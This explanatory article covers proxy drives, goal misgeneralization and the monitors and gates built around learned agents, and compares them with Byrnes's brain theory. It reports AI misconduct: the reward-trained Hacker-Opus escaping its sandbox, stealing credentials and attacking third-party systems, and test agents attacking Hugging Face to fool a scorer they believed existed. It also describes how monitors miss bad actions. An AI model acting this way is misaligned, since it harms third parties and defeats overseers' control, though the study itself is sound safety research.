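# Learned agents with proxy drives and monitors that check them against the intended objective

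## What are proxy drives, and what does it mean to check them?

A proxy drive is a motivation that an AI agent acquires because it correlated with a high score in training, although it is not what the designers were scoring. The agent behaves well while the correlation holds and may behave badly once it breaks. Designers can respond by changing the training. They can also accept that the drive may be wrong and add a check, in which a separate process compares what the agent does, plans or wants with what the designers intended, and a mechanism stops or replaces whatever fails the comparison.

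Proxy drives are a concept from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. Much of the vocabulary goes back to a theoretical paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). The checks come from computer security and software verification. Engineers now build them around language-model agents, programs in which a language model picks actions such as sending a message or running code.

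### Training selects on the score

Engineers choose a scoring rule for a learned agent instead of writing its behaviour line by line. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the score. The score depends only on what the agent did, not on why it did it.

Hubinger and colleagues express this as one search inside another, on the simplifying assumption that the agent plans perfectly. Write T for the objective that training scores, D for the objective that the agent itself pursues, θ for the parameters and π for the policy, meaning the rule by which the agent picks its actions. Then:

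θ* = argmax E[T(π(θ))], where π(θ) = argmax E[D(π | θ)]

Training picks the parameters whose policy earns the most T on average, and the agent picks the policy that earns the most D. D affects training only through the behaviour it produces, so training can produce any D whose best policy happens to score well on T.

The same paper gives a small example of the difficulty. Suppose that in training a button turns on a lamp ten seconds after each press, nothing else turns it on, and the score measures lamplight. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants button presses will both press as often as they can, so selection on behaviour cannot favour one over the other. A careful observer could work out from the training data that the light earned the reward, because the reward arrives with the light and not with the press, but selection on behaviour does not use this timing.

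A proxy can have an advantage over the scored outcome because it saves the agent some of the work of figuring out, in each new situation, what leads to that outcome. Hubinger and colleagues compare human beings, whom evolution selected for leaving descendants but who care about things like food and pain. A child who cared only about descendants would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likewise expect agents to learn proxies that depend on simpler features than the scored outcome or that are satisfied more often.

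Very different motives can lead to the same behavior in training. The post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes an agent that wants reward for its own sake, another that wants long-term power and goes along with training to get it, and a third with a patchwork of proxy drives fitted to its training tasks. In the post's simplified model, all three would behave the same way in training, but they could behave differently afterwards.

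### Three objectives and two gaps

Designers training a robot to clean floors want clean rooms and no damage to anything in them. This is the intended objective, which is what the designers want the agent to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down correctly. Training needs a score that a computer can calculate, so they use something measurable, such as the share of the floor that is free of dust, averaged over a session. This score is the training objective, a reward to raise or a loss to lower, by which training selects the agent. The robot also has a drive of its own, which nobody chooses directly.

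Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the intended objective and the training objective. A dust score that doesn't account for houseplants leaves that gap open. Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the training objective and the agent's own objective, which is where proxy drives arise. Improving the dust score would not by itself improve the robot's drive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a project can have both problems at once, when the designers specify the goal imperfectly and the agent then generalizes badly from what they did specify.

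Papers use different names for these objectives. Hubinger and colleagues call the training objective the "base objective" and the agent's own objective the "mesa-objective". Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the "intended objective", so their terms don't cover the outer gap between that reward and what the designers want.

Researchers also disagree about what a word like "drive" implies about an agent's internals. For Hubinger and colleagues, an agent has an objective of its own only if it internally searches through possible actions or plans and ranks them by a goal that it explicitly represents. They contrast this with a bottle cap, which keeps water in because a person designed it to, but does not search for anything. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires much less. An observer only has to be able to view the behaviour as solving some task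 well, and the agent need not contain a represented goal or a "desire". This weaker reading is safer for most present systems, whose internals are hard to interpret. The distinction matters later, because a monitor that reads an agent's motives needs the agent to represent them internally.

### Two cleaning robots

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner gap with two robots that clean well in training. One values the number of times it has swept a dusty floor, and the other values the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner.

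A robot that values sweeping earns a good score in training because sweeping a dusty floor leaves it clean. The paper calls this side-effect alignment, meaning that pursuing the drive raises the training objective in the training situations. If the robot discovers once in use that it can scatter the swept-up dust back over the floor, it will do so in order to sweep again.

With the dust-collecting robot, the causation runs the other way. In training, the easiest dust to reach is on the floor, so the robot cleans the floor to fill its vacuum cleaner. This is instrumental alignment, in which the agent pursues the training objective because doing so increases the thing it values. If a potted plant is within reach, the robot vacuums up the soil instead, because that fills the vacuum cleaner faster.

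Neither robot will necessarily respond to what tempts the other. The collector would lose some of what it values by scattering dust. The sweeper's drive doesn't count soil in a pot as a dusty floor, though nothing in that drive would keep it from tipping the pot over to make one. A designer who tested the sweeper beside a houseplant might well find nothing wrong with it.

The two cases are instances of a more general pattern in which a third quantity raises both the training score and the thing the agent values. The agent increases that quantity to get what it values, and the score rises as a result. A proxy drive requires only that this link hold in training.

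A wrong objective can also pass because the agent has a false belief. In an example from the same paper, a robot wants as little stuff as possible to exist and wrongly believes that the dirt it picks up is destroyed. It cleans diligently, but correcting that belief is enough to end the good behaviour, even if the room stays exactly the same.

### When the difference comes out

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use. Some shifts are harmless, such as new wallpaper, which gives neither robot a reason to behave differently. A shift can cause trouble only if it leads to a distinguishing situation, one in which pursuing the proxy and pursuing the intended objective produce different behaviour.

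In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a situation non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. A situation is distinguishing by a margin C if some policy that is best for the proxy scores more than C below the best achievable score on the true goal. No amount of training in non-distinguishing situations can count against a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly.

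A few distinguishing situations may not help much either, because real training stops when performance is good enough. Suppose that true scores run from 0 to 1 and that training accepts any robot whose average comes within 0.02 of the best possible. If plant pots stand in no more than 2 of every 100 training rooms, a robot that scores zero in those rooms and perfectly in the rest still passes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that when the share of distinguishing situations in training is no larger than the tolerance, some acceptable policy pursues the proxy perfectly in use. Its average true score there falls short of the best by more than C times the share of distinguishing situations in use. With pots in 90% of homes and a margin C of 0.5, the shortfall exceeds 0.45. The theorem shows that training can accept such a policy, but experiments are needed to find out how often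 it produces one.

When it does, the result is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent that received correct rewards in training competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations. This differs from an ordinary breakdown because the agent remains competent. The collector at the plant pot has kept all its abilities, unlike a robot that jams itself against an unfamiliar doorframe. Langosco and colleagues, who produced the effect in game-playing agents, consider it potentially the more dangerous failure, since a capable agent can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

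### Agent, monitor, standard and gate

If designers suspect that their robot has a proxy drive, they can leave the agent as it is and build a check around it. The monitor is a process that runs separately from the agent's own choice of action and compares the agent's behaviour, plans or internal states with a standard. This standard stands in for the intended objective and may be a score, a written rule, a goal that the designers held out of training, or a learned judge. The gate acts on the monitor's verdict by allowing, blocking, replacing or deferring the action. The fallback is what happens after a refusal.

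Suppose the dust collector is beside the plant and issues a command to move the nozzle to the pot and switch on the suction. The monitor checks the command before it reaches the motors, using a rule that permits suction only at floor level. The nozzle would end up thirty centimetres above the floor, so the monitor flags a violation and the gate withholds the command, leaving the soil in the pot. The fallback might be a full stop, a simple controller that sweeps in straight lines, or a message asking the owner what to do. The robot still values dust in its vacuum cleaner, so unless it is retrained, it may well propose the pot again tomorrow.

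The same rule will also lead the monitor to make mistakes. A false alarm is an acceptable action that the monitor flags, such as cleaning a windowsill when the owner has asked for it. A miss is a bad action that the monitor passes, such as the sweeper scattering dust with its brush while the suction is off.

Software for language-model agents already follows much the same sequence. In *Soteria* (2026), the monitor keeps a record of every tool call the agent has made. When the agent proposes another, the monitor provisionally adds it to the record, without a result, and checks the extended record against the written safety specifications. If the call violates one, the monitor blocks it and returns a reason. Otherwise the tool runs, and the monitor records the result and rechecks any specification that depended on it. At the end of the task, the monitor also looks for obligations the agent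 never met, which no check on a single action could catch.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar cycle, in which the monitor predicts what state the call would lead to and judges that state. If the gate blocks the call, the agent receives structured feedback and can try something else, which is a mild fallback. A shield is a stricter gate that engineers compute from a formal safety rule. It removes or overwrites unsafe actions.

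*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) gives a practical reason to put the check outside the agent. Proving an open-ended agent safe would require covering every policy it might ever produce, which may be intractable. A small trusted mechanism between the agent and the world has a simpler task because it only has to check the current action, but its verdicts cover only the runs it observes. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which uses "gate" for the monitor and the gate together, accepts the same limitation. It assumes nothing about the agent and requires only that the checker be out of the agent's reach. Its checks are hand-written code rather than formulas in a formal logic, so the monitor itself needs to be measured.

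### What the monitor compares with

The robot's monitor checked its behavior against a rule about nozzle height, not against the intended objective. The designers wanted clean rooms and no damage, and they chose that rule because a machine could test it, much as they had chosen the dust score.

This substitution is hard to avoid. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) give the example of a self-driving car. Nobody knows how to express "drive safely and comfortably" fully as a loss function, so engineers may train the car to imitate human drivers. The model can then improve its average score by predicting routine driving more accurately, even while it responds less safely to rare hazards. They allow one exception, proving a precisely stated theorem, because a sound proof checker tests for exactly what people want, a valid proof. Few tasks outside mathematics have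 a test that matches the goal so closely.

Asking the user does not remove the difficulty. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) observes that people state their requirements with only a partial idea of what they need. In its opening example, an agent treats the instruction as its whole objective and delivers software that charges a customer twice. A monitor that checked the work only against the literal instruction could have approved it.

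So the monitor's standard can have an outer gap of its own, and it matters where that gap lies. Suppose the cleaning robot's monitor uses the old dust score as its standard, and the collector finishes the floor before it turns to the plant. Soil vacuumed straight from the pot never touches the floor, so the score stays perfect and the gate stays open while the collector empties the pot.

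## Can a trained agent hold motivations that differ from its training target?

For some years, the case for proxy drives rested largely on thought experiments like the cleaning robots. Langosco and colleagues then set out to produce such drives in trained agents, using simple video games in which the reward was correct throughout.

### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. The game generates a new level each time, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. But in every training level the researchers put the coin at the far right, against a wall. When they later placed it at random, the agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

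"Get the coin" and "go right" earned identical scores throughout training, and the agents learned something much closer to "go right". The coin still had a little influence on their behavior. Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it by chance. Their agents missed the coin less often than such an agent would, even when it had always been at the end of the level in training.

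When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents became much better at going after it in the test levels. A mouse in a maze game needed more variation. It had learned to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner, and it kept running there after the cheese had moved. The researchers then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, so a proxy can survive training that it doesn't fit perfectly.

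In another game, Keys and Chests, the agent came to seek keys for their own sake. Only opening chests earns reward, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent did well by collecting every key it could find. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only displayed its inventory.

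Some cases are less clearly mistakes. In a second maze, the mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Following either colour or shape would have earned the same reward in training, so this counts as a wrong goal only if the designers wanted the mouse to seek lines.

### Two proxies in one agent

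Each CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. Training used the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. One might expect those estimates to show which goal the agent was pursuing.

Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had learned a proxy too. To test whether the actor shared it, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. An actor that followed the critic would have stopped there or turned back. Instead, the trained actor went through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far.

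The actor had learned to go right, while the critic assigned high value to being at the wall. Neither had learned to target the coin, so anyone who used this critic as a monitor would have been checking one proxy against another. Repairing the critic might not be enough, because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, an actor could still pursue a wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

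### Beyond purpose-built levels

Shah and colleagues looked for the effect in other kinds of systems and found one case that nobody had designed. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing it for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot often led the way, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than if it had moved at random, even though it could see its rewards falling. Nobody had rewarded it for following, but a side task in training had it predict where the partner was, which may have made following easier to learn.

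Running an agent for longer than it ran in training can reveal a motivation that differs from its training target. In a small grid game, an agent earned points for collecting apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always around. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples. It still collected plenty, so its behavior differed only in degree from that of an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

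Shah and colleagues also produced a wrong goal in a language model without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks the user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when an expression had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

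These examples show that the effect occurs. However, Shah and colleagues built many of them to demonstrate it, and they acknowledge that such examples provide little information about how likely it is in practice.

### When the telling cases are too rare

The houseplant example drew on Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, under which training can fail to rule out a proxy-pursuing agent if distinguishing situations are rare enough. Let α be the share of distinguishing situations, or levels, in training and β the share in use. As before, scores run from 0 to 1 and C is the margin. The theorem requires α to be no larger than ε, the shortfall that training tolerates.

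This example uses α = ε = 0.01 and keeps β = 0.9 and C = 0.5 from the houseplant example. The agent pursues the proxy perfectly in every level and, when there are several ways to do so, chooses one that is bad for the true goal. In 99% of training levels, it loses none of the true goal's score. In the other 1%, it can lose at most the whole score of 1. Once deployed, it loses more than 0.5 in nine levels out of ten.

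Shortfall in training ≤ α × 1 = 0.01 = ε

Shortfall in use > β × C = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

Whether training would find such an agent depends on what the network and the training algorithm make easy to learn, and the theorem does not account for this.

To remedy this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing the training objective. Ordinary training maximizes the average score over a fixed mix of levels. Their alternative uses regret, the difference between a policy's score in a level and the best score any policy could get there. In minimax regret training, an adversary picks levels where the agent's regret is as high as possible, and training tries to minimize that worst case. If a mouse ignores the cheese and heads for the corner, the adversary can keep moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

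Theorem 2 guarantees that a policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret also scores within ε of the best possible score in use, however the mix of levels shifts. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level, and the smallest worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the mix in use. In the worked case, the possible loss drops from more than 0.45 to at most 0.01.

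For this guarantee to hold, the designers need an adversary that can produce the kinds of levels the agent will later meet, and a reward that is correct in those unusual levels. The adversary must also find the worst levels, although a weaker one only loosens the bound in proportion. If the agent can't see everything about its level, the guarantee holds in a modified form.

Producing levels that distinguish the intended objective from a proxy may be the hardest part. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book Alice's meetings with friends in restaurants, and kept doing so during it. An adversary could have exposed this only if someone had thought to make the presence of a pandemic a variable. If designers can't find distinguishing situations before the agent is used, they may need a different approach, such as an agent that asks an expert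 for help.

To test real training methods, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid mazes and varied α, the share of training levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, from 0.00001 to 0.1. In two of the mazes, agents trained on randomly sampled levels pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues had needed 2% in CoinRun, so designers have no general threshold to aim for.

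Regret-based methods needed fewer of these levels. They store levels where the agent's regret appears to be high and train on those more often. In the maze where the cheese usually lay in the corner, every regret-based method still worked when these levels made up 1% of the total. The most flexible method also edited stored levels to make new ones. When the researchers gave it exact regret values, calculated by solving each maze with an algorithm, it worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

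Computing exact regret is practical only in small mazes. Elsewhere, a method has to estimate the best possible score, for instance from the highest score the agent has reached in that level. In Keys and Chests, this estimate was too low in the distinguishing levels because they had few chests, so agents rarely got a high score there by luck. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than training on randomly sampled levels.

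### Language models and the pursuit of a score

With language models, it is harder to tell whether a failure comes from a flawed training score or from the model learning a different goal than the one scored. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected that it had trained mostly on innocent questions and had learned to be informative even when the answer could cause harm. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the model had learned what the score rewarded.

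*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment. The researchers trained a model in the class of Anthropic's Opus on 80 production environments they knew were open to reward hacking, meaning that a model could collect the reward by cheating instead of doing the task. In simulated security tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked a third party's systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. In its written reasoning, it expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. The version from before this training never made an unauthorized attack.

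Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no misbehaviour that would have scored well. The researchers found no evidence that it was trying to preserve itself or to collect reward beyond the current episode. They describe it as seeking reward on the episode.

No designer would want that motive, but it doesn't clearly differ from the training target, because the environments did reward cheating. The mismatch is mainly between the score and what the designers of such environments intended. Hacker-Opus is therefore better evidence that a bad score can produce a dangerous motive than that a good score can.

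A post titled *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a milder outcome, in which a model learned some context-dependent ways of cheating and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments. It did not become more broadly misaligned, and it generalized very little beyond seeking success when success was fairly easy to get. The post contrasts this with a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which supervised training on insecure code led models to give malicious advice and to assert that humans should be enslaved. The model in the post resembles Hacker-Opus in that neither became misaligned across the board, but Hacker-Opus would go to far greater lengths for a score.

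*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) puts less weight on reward. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters in its initial training on text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Predicting what a model will do would then require considering what kind of character it is playing as well as what correlated with reward. The insecure-code result fits this account well, since a character who deliberately writes bad code may be unpleasant in other ways. Hacker-Opus fits less neatly because its misconduct remained connected to graders, although a character could also be ruthless on tests and otherwise decent.

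The behavioral selection model explains motives by how well the behaviour they cause does in training, so it does not show which of these accounts is right. The post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* recommends it for the short to medium term but acknowledges that it leaves out how an AI's reflection and deliberation might change its motives. This omission is serious for models that reason at length before they act.

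### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' reasoning. The researchers' findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

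The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which required them to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the flaw, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and stealing the answers seems to have mattered less to them. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI was not running any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

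This looks like the motive of Hacker-Opus, except that the agents were trying to satisfy a scorer they wrongly believed existed. Qi and colleagues ran simulations based on the incident and tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for such attacks.

But reward seeking doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others cheat. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this. Many of the volunteers believed they had already forfeited their score, and other agents recruited them by telling them they had nothing to lose, but that alone is not a reason to help. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was unethical and outside their task. They thought it would be useful to the group, and they were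 generally inclined to help their "peers".

That inclination might come from training a model to be a helpful assistant, but the investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. The agents' impossible tasks, large budgets and ability to talk to each other also contributed. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active in the group joined in. According to a passage quoted in an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, at least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused.

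All of this relies on what the agents wrote while reasoning. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published, though they report that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text.

### What behaviour can establish about motives

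A sceptic could object that all of this evidence is behaviour, including the written reasoning, and that calling it a motive adds nothing.

Langosco and colleagues propose a way to test whether an agent has a goal. They compare two explanations of its path, one in which it is pursuing some goal and one in which it maps situations to moves without any goal. In a small grid world, they calculated how probable each explanation made the observed path. The goal-seeking explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for a policy that walked reliably to where the goal used to be, but only about 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point changed. Both policies fail at the task, so the calculation shows a difference between them that their failure alone does not. The calculation was feasible because each candidate goal was a single square of the grid, and it quickly becomes intractable in larger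 environments.

Claims about motives can also be tested. "Go right" and "go to the wall" explained the CoinRun actor's behaviour equally well until the researchers made the wall permeable, and then only "go right" predicted what it did. A description that keeps making correct predictions is useful whether or not the network contains anything like a desire. Shah and colleagues, who also define goals by behaviour, call behaviour goal misgeneralization only if the agent was capable of the intended task. They would check this by seeing whether a small amount of further tuning gets the agent to do that task.

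The sceptic is right that any finite record of behaviour fits many goals. This matters more for deciding whether a well-behaved language model is safe than for predicting a simple game agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) takes a middle position and uses the term "internally-represented goals". These include explicit learned models of reward and less explicit representations that play a similar role. If an agent has such goals, a monitor might be able to read them.

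### Whether capable agents outgrow their proxies

Another objection accepts that agents acquire proxy drives but expects them to fade as agents become more capable. It concerns what alignment researchers call a wrapper-mind, an agent whose reasoning always serves one fixed goal. To do well in unfamiliar situations, an agent needs general machinery for working out what to do, and training strengthens this machinery only when its output raises the score. For example, if an agent in a racing game uses the machinery to plan a faster race, training reinforces both the machinery and the habit of using it for racing, but there is no such reinforcement when the agent uses it to plan driving in doughnuts.

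According to this argument, a weak planner can pursue a rough proxy without lowering its score much, but as its planning improves, it will find cases where pursuing the proxy doesn't achieve the target. The agent then either stops improving or moves its drive closer to the target. Defenders of the argument allow one important exception: an agent that understands its training could score well on purpose while keeping a different goal.

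Under the definitions behind Theorem 1, if an agent comes within ε of the best training score, and distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, then its average loss in those levels is at most ε/α. With α and ε both at 0.01, the limit is 1, which rules out nothing. If better training brings ε down to 0.001, the limit falls to 0.1, which rules out an agent that loses half the score in every such level. The pressure towards the target therefore grows as the agent gets better, but when α is zero there is no pressure, however capable the agent becomes.

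The designers don't fully control α either. What an agent learns depends partly on what it does, and a mouse that always heads for the corner seldom learns how much reward the cheese elsewhere would bring. The argument also relies on the assumption that reward alone shapes the agent, but a language model learns a great deal from predicting text before it receives any reward. Even where the pressure works, it pushes towards the score, and in environments like those of Hacker-Opus, a drive that fits the score more closely is worse.

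An agent with a wrong goal can also do more harm as it becomes more skilled. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans with a model of how the world works and a model of what is rewarding. If the model of reward is biased, improving the model of the world may only help the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

Shah and colleagues observed an agent becoming skilled before it learned the right goal in a game about chopping trees. The agent earned reward for each tree it cut, and trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. It learned continuously, with no separate test. At first it was so clumsy that cutting faster was always better, and its rewards didn't distinguish cutting as fast as possible from cutting sustainably. Once it became good at cutting, it usually felled the whole forest. After a long period of almost no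 reward, it learned to leave the trees alone when they were scarce, and both the forest and its score recovered. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero in other runs, the agent still cut down every tree and could never recover, because none grew back.

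## Do human brains pair learned motivations with an innate check?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks human brains have something like the monitor that the agents that hoarded keys or cut down whole forests lacked. In his theory, most of the brain learns about the world and comes up with things to do, while a small, largely innate part accepts or rejects each idea.

His account of such an arrangement in a living learner is the most detailed, but the theory is contested, and he presents it as his current belief, not as a consensus among neuroscientists. He first published it in 2022 in a series of posts about "brain-like AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence that works on the brain's principles. He revised the whole series in January 2026, as *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* explains, and rewrote parts of it again in June.

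### How a thought gets through

One of the posts, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, proposes that more than 90% of the human brain starts out with nothing useful in it. Byrnes calls this part the Learning Subsystem, and it includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. Its early outputs are nearly random and might make a young animal twitch, but experience turns them into skilled behaviour. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Its circuits come from the genome and produce innate drives and reflexes. For example, a brainstem circuit makes a mouse run when a dark shape expands overhead, because the shape is often a bird.

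A decision starts in the Thought Generator, which corresponds roughly to the cortex. It produces a thought, such as a memory, a plan or a command to stand up. Perception and knowledge limit which thoughts it can produce, so a person at a desk in Boston can imagine diving off Madagascar but can't think that she is doing it.

The Thought Assessors then score the thought. There are perhaps hundreds or thousands of these learned predictors, and each predicts one signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as the signal for salivating or crying. An especially important one predicts valence, the brain's overall estimate of how good or bad a thought is. The assessors take their input from the neurons that encode the thought, so they can respond to something that is only imagined. Thinking about kittens shivering in cold rain may be enough to bring on tears.

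The Steering Subsystem combines these predictions with its own information, such as pain and hunger signals, and sets the actual valence. If the valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and the Thought Generator produces another. If it is positive, the thought persists and can start to control behaviour. Someone who thinks of going to the gym and then of going to a café is comparing the two plans in this way.

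The Steering Subsystem also supplies the training signals. Each assessor adjusts towards what it should have predicted, and the Thought Generator learns to produce thoughts that get a high valence.

The Thought Assessors and the Steering Subsystem together act as a monitor that evaluates plans against the innate drives. The valence signal operates the gate, and the fallback for a rejected plan is another thought. This monitor evaluates plans before they become movements, whereas the cleaning robot's monitor checked only commands on their way to the motors.

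Byrnes separates the assessors from the Thought Generator because a process that could both search for highly rated thoughts and adjust the ratings would soon give everything the highest possible rating. Alignment researchers call this wireheading: an agent takes control of its own reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The assessors therefore learn only from the Steering Subsystem's signals. People can't simply decide what their assessors will predict, but they can influence the predictions somewhat by choosing what to think about.

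### From the first bite to the order

Byrnes illustrates the theory with his own wish for another slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake he had eaten once, two years earlier. As he lifted the first forkful on that occasion, his assessors predicted something mildly pleasant. He might have said, and believed, that the cake would be wonderful, but that belief was in his Thought Generator and had little effect on the assessors.

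Then he tasted it. Taste signals travel to both the cortex and the medulla, in the brainstem. Innate circuits fed by the medulla responded with hormones, salivation and a strongly positive valence. The assessors had predicted a much weaker response, and the error changed them so that they began to predict the same strong reaction whenever the concept "myself eating prinsesstårta" became active. Byrnes calls this step credit assignment. It turned an innate response to certain tastes into a desire for one particular cake, which the genome doesn't describe.

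The desire can now guide a plan. An idle thought about the cake has a slightly positive valence, the thought of a possible way to get some has a higher valence, and the decision to get it has the highest of the three. Early in his life, idle thoughts sometimes led to plans and plans sometimes led to eating, so the assessors learned to assign some of the value of eating to the earlier steps. Each thought that brings the cake closer tends to displace the one before it, and he ends up calling the bakery.

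Byrnes admits he has no rigorous model of this stage. One reader objected that a vivid fantasy of eating the cake should activate the concept more strongly than looking for a cash machine on a map, even though the trip to the cash machine is more likely to lead to eating cake. Byrnes replied that the cortex must contain some signal that distinguishes workable plans from fantasies, and that the assessors learn to use it. In his January revision, he left open what that signal is.

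The innate circuits can also resist a plan. Suppose Byrnes wants to call and order the cake for next week but feels sick today. An assessor predicts that the call will lead to eating, and the Steering Subsystem, which has its own information about the nausea, lowers the valence. The prospect of the cake may still outweigh this. Or he may think of himself as a sensible person who plans ahead, which activates different assessors and may get a higher valence. In that case the gate passes the call it resisted a moment earlier, because he is thinking about it differently. This helps a person with an upset stomach, but it would be a weakness in a monitor meant to stop bad plans however the agent describes them to itself.

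### How independent the check is

Byrnes distinguishes a mode in which the Steering Subsystem adopts the assessors' learned valence prediction from one in which it overrides that prediction, though he suspects real brains blend the two. An override needs a reason, which may come from the innate senses or from another assessor. For example, if an animal short of salt expects a salty taste, the Steering Subsystem can assign a positive valence even though the learned prediction is negative. When the Steering Subsystem adopts the prediction, essentially all the information that determines whether a thought is kept comes from the learned part of the brain. The innate check therefore contributes most when someone is already eating the cake, and much less when a plan is still a week from completion.

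Byrnes thinks a hunger striker's urge to eat and wish for freedom both come ultimately from innate drives, though the striker may feel that the first comes from the body and the second from reason. He thinks social drives such as pride are probably behind the political commitment. He argues that reasons have to end somewhere, and that without an innate drive nothing would explain why the striker cares about freedom rather than about ironing dollar bills. He points out that MuZero, a game-playing program, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. It would therefore also be a mistake to treat either innate drives or learned motivations as the wise part that restrains the other.

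On this view, the Steering Subsystem has no goals and no understanding of itself. If a person considered surgery to alter it, and the scorecard looked good, it would approve the plan. Only a drive that happens to make tampering unattractive would protect the monitor from the learner.

### What natural selection favoured and what the brain checks

Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. An essay in the magazine Asterisk about Byrnes's theory explains why brains don't reward survival or reproduction directly. Such a reward would come too late to teach an animal much, since by then it would have died or failed to mate. Brains instead reward things that tended to lead to survival and reproduction, such as food, warmth, play and company.

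The brain doesn't represent fitness as a goal, so nothing in it checks plans against fitness. Contraception is the usual example. The reference page *Inner Alignment* notes that people who use birth control still get the pleasure that evolution attached to attempts at reproduction. The innate check is working normally in this case, but its standard doesn't include having children.

A beginners' post also called *Inner Alignment* prompted a dispute about why fitness is missing from human motivations. One explanation is that computing how an action will affect fitness is too hard. A commenter doubted this, because people easily form the concept "my kids", but many young men want a lot of sex without wanting a lot of children. Byrnes's theory suggests another explanation, that the concept exists only after learning and the genome has no way to find the neurons that hold it.

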